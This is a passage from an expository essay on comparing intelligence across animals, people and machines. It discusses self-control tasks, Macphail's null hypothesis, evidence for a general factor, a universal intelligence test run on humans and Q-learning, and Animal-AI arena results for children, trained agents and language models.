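| Chimpanzee | 100% |
| Raven | 100% |
| Orangutan | 99% |
| Jackdaw | 97% |
| Bonobo | 95% |
| Gorilla | 94% |
| New Caledonian crow | 92% |
| Rhesus macaque | 80% |
| Domestic dog | 79% |

A chimpanzee's brain is about 26 times the size of a raven's, yet both species had perfect scores, so brain size does not predict scores across such different animals. It did predict them among the ten bird species with results. The task may be too easy to separate ravens from chimpanzees, so their perfect scores don't show that the two are equal.

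The cylinder task also has no obvious chance baseline. A random choice between two objects is right half the time, but for the cylinder, researchers would have to decide what counts as random behaviour, such as pushing the head in every direction equally often or wandering round the room. Until they do, a score of 79% can't be converted into K or compared with 79% on another task.

The container task does have a natural baseline, but its scoring made poor use of it. With three containers, an animal searching at random would be right one time in three. An animal stuck in its old habit would always go to A and never be right. Each animal had only one trial, compared with ten on the cylinder. Kabadayi and colleagues object that MacLean's team apparently also counted a search in the middle container as a failure of self-control, although the animals had never found food there and had no habit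 to suppress. They add that neither task tests self-control in the usual sense, which is giving up a small reward now for a larger one later.

Their most serious doubt concerns what the animals knew beforehand. The crows, ravens and jackdaws had lived with transparent objects since they were young. Four of MacLean's bird species, including zebra finches and song sparrows, got better over their ten trials, which suggests they were still learning what a transparent surface is. A finch that bumps into the tube may have plenty of self-control but not know that anything is there. This supports Chollet's demand that researchers control for priors, and it shows that testing every species with the same apparatus does not control for them.

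### Macphail's null hypothesis

The psychologist Euan Macphail had turned this kind of doubt into a general argument in the 1980s. When a species fails a test, he argued, the reason may be that it can't perceive the signals well, can't easily make the required movement or doesn't want the reward enough. Experimenters can conclude that it is less intelligent only after ruling out all such explanations. Macphail reviewed a large literature on fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals and found no difference that clearly couldn't be explained in these ways. He therefore proposed, as a null hypothesis, that all vertebrates are equally intelligent except humans, whom he set apart because of language.

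Learning sets are one of his better cases. After Harlow, researchers compared how fast different species improved from problem to problem, and rhesus monkeys ranked near the top and rats near the bottom. But the tests were visual, and rats rely heavily on smell. In 1974 Burton Slotnick and Howard Katz gave rats problems with odours, and the rats formed learning sets readily, so the earlier ranking had partly reflected differences in eyesight.

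One objection to Macphail's claim is that nobody could ever refute it, because a defender can always think of another reason why an animal failed. Another is that failing to prove a difference does not prove equality. M. E. Bitterman had suggested making the question testable by varying the conditions systematically. If fish fail whether they are hungry or well fed, whether rewards are large or small, and with every kind of signal they can detect, motivation and perception become poor explanations.

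Alan Kamil recommended measuring the same ability with several tests that make different incidental demands. With Deborah Olson and others (1995), he tested four related species of bird that store food. Clark's nutcrackers, which depend heavily on stored seeds in winter, were among the best at remembering locations but had no such advantage with colours. The birds faced similar equipment in both tests, so clumsiness or lack of appetite can't easily explain why their ranking changed. This is good evidence against the claim that all differences between species come from perception or motivation. It doesn't support ranking species on a single scale of intelligence, though, because the difference concerned one kind of memory.

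Macphail's argument is a bigger problem for some definitions than for others. Krakauer's comparison with chance, K and universal intelligence all score what an agent does, so they give the same score to an animal that can't see a signal and one that can't learn from it. This makes them easy to apply, but it also means that, by these definitions, a person who puts on a blindfold becomes less intelligent. To avoid this result, one could treat the eyes as part of the environment and test the animal only with signals it can detect. Chollet's formula can distinguish the two animals because it counts as experience only the information that training offers the particular learner. To use it, experimenters would have to know what the animal perceives, which Macphail said they had failed to establish.

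### Whether animals have a general factor

If animals had something like *g*, the common factor in people's results on mental tests, a single score would be more informative, because an animal's results on a few problems would help to predict its results on others. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* (2020) argues against looking for "one cognition". For example, trained pigeons can tell Monet's paintings from Picasso's, and can tell harmless tissue from cancerous tissue about as well as experienced pathologists. The paper attributes both abilities to a specific adaptation for recognising patterns. A pigeon that does as well as a pathologist at identifying cancerous tissue may therefore do much worse at other tasks.

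Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik (2017) reviewed the evidence for general intelligence in animals and found it reasonably good in mice and primates. For example, Louis Matzel and colleagues (2003) gave 56 mice five learning tasks that differed in the senses, movements and rewards involved, and a single factor accounted for 38% of the variation in the mice's performance. Burkart and colleagues also warn that what looks like a separate, inborn module may be a skill the animal learned through a general ability and practised until it became automatic.

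Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues (2020), who were more sceptical, combined 555 correlations between cognitive tests on animals and found an average of 0.185, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. At that average, an animal's score on one test accounts for about 3% of the variation in scores on another. In people, correlations between mental tests are usually 0.3 or more.

These two findings are closer than they look. If k tests all correlate with each other at r, the first factor accounts for a share of

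(1 + (k − 1)r)/k

of the total variation. With five tests and r = 0.185, the share is 35%, almost as much as in Matzel's mice. With no correlation at all it would still be 20%, because each of the five tests contributes a fifth. The share therefore has a chance baseline of its own, and 38% has to be compared with 20% rather than with zero. In small samples the baseline is higher still, since some tests will correlate by accident.

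Unreliable tests, however, make correlations look too weak. An animal may do badly because it was sleepy or startled. If only half of the variation in each test reflects lasting differences between animals, an observed correlation of 0.185 corresponds to a real one of 0.37. Animal tests are often short, so this correction could be large, but researchers can't make it unless they test the same animals repeatedly.

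Some newer studies found stronger factors. Benjamin Ashton and colleagues (2018) gave wild Australian magpies four tasks, and one factor accounted for almost two-thirds of the variation. In 2024, Enikő Kubinyi's group reported a general factor in 129 pet dogs that had taken seven tests. Dogs with higher scores were also more inclined to explore. Curiosity may help a dog learn, or bold dogs may do better on most tests for reasons that have little to do with intelligence, which is Macphail's problem again.

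A general factor would support Legg and Hutter's practice of averaging over many environments, but it would not put different species on one scale. A score on that factor, like an IQ, only ranks an individual within a population, so we can't use it to compare the brightest of Matzel's mice with a magpie.

Comparisons between species often show that they differ in their strengths as well as their overall scores. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On physical problems, such as tracking hidden food, comparing quantities and using tools, the children and the chimpanzees both averaged 68%. On social problems, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze, the children averaged 74% and the chimpanzees 36%. On this evidence, whether a toddler is more intelligent than a chimpanzee, and by how much,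 depends on the weight given to the social problems. The experimenters were all human, which may have made the social problems easier for the children.

### People and a simple program on a universal test

Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues (2011), including Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, gave 20 people and a Q-learning program a test derived from universal intelligence. The test used seven worlds with between three and nine connected cells. Two objects moved through each world by the same rule. One left rewards and the other left penalties, so a player had to work out which to follow. The worlds were balanced, meaning that random play averages zero.

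Both the people and the program scored well above zero, and their averages did not differ significantly. Q-learning keeps a table of how much reward each action has led to in each situation. It can't hold a conversation or plan a holiday, and it can't use what it learned in one of these worlds unless the situations in the next are identical. Insa-Cabrera and his co-authors took the result as a reason to doubt the test rather than as evidence that the program was as intelligent as a person.

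The worlds were tiny and each session lasted only a few dozen moves, so people had little opportunity to benefit from longer plans or knowledge they already had. The test also scored each world separately and gave no credit for getting better from one world to the next, the kind of improvement Harlow had measured in monkeys. It therefore left out much of what Chollet and Krakauer value in human intelligence.

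Seven worlds are a very small sample of all computable environments, as a defender of universal intelligence could point out, but the simplicity weights favour small worlds like these. A larger sample would contain some richer environments, each with a very small weight. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues responded by proposing environments with other agents in them, which would reward the ability to predict and cooperate with those agents. That is a sensible change, but it means that simplicity alone would no longer determine which problems count.

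Earlier results had been more encouraging. Halmes (2013), in *Measurements of collective machine intelligence*, recounts that people's scores on Hernández-Orallo's test of letter sequences were closely related to their IQs, although the test's difficulty was set mathematically rather than by a population's average performance. Such a correlation shows that a test can rank people much as IQ tests do, but not that it can compare people with programs, because abilities that go together in people may not go together in a machine.

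### Animal experiments for machines

Animal-AI is a simulated three-dimensional arena where researchers can give machines the kinds of tests that zoologists give animals. Matthew Crosby, Benjamin Beyret and Marta Halina introduced it in 2019 with a competition. The agent sees the arena from ground level and can turn and move forwards or backwards. Green and yellow balls serve as food. The arena can also contain walls, ramps, transparent barriers, boxes to push and zones that end the attempt.

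Competitors could train their agents with all these objects, but the organisers kept the 900 tests secret. This resembles Chollet's design, which also builds unseen problems from known parts. The ten groups of tests ranged from finding food in the open to remembering where it had rolled out of sight or using an object as a tool. The best entries passed fewer than half the tests.

Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues (2022) gave a selection of the tests to 52 children aged six to ten and compared their results with those of 30 agents from the competition. Children and agents did about equally well at simple navigation. The children did much better when they had to take a detour, work out where food must be by ruling out other places, or remember that an object still existed behind a wall. Neither group did well at using tools. Children of every age tested did better than the agents on most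 tests.

The result supports Chollet's view that long practice can produce skill without much ability to handle new problems. But it isn't a clean measure of skill-acquisition efficiency, because the agents had practised in the arena for millions of steps and the children had spent years among solid objects. The total scores also don't measure how far the children and the trained agents were above chance. An agent that moves at random will sometimes run into food in an open arena but will almost never reach food behind a series of barriers, so researchers would need to run a random agent on each test and subtract its score.

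Matteo Mecattaf and colleagues (2024) later connected language models to the arena. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro received images of what the agent saw and replied with short commands to turn or move forwards. They completed some of the tests without any special training, so they could be compared with the children and the competition entries. The children did better than all three models. These results are a poor guide to newer models that have done far better on ARC-AGI-3.

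Macphail's argument applies to machines too. A language model that fails to reach food behind a barrier may not understand barriers, or it may misjudge a distance in the image and stop a step too early. The harness made a similar difference to ARC scores. Researchers can separate these explanations better in Animal-AI than in many animal experiments, because they can keep the arena, the images and the commands the same and change one thing at a time. The competition agents succeeded at simple navigation, so poor steering is an unlikely reason for their failure at detours. A language model would likewise have to reach food at various distances in the open before anyone could blame a failed detour on its reasoning.
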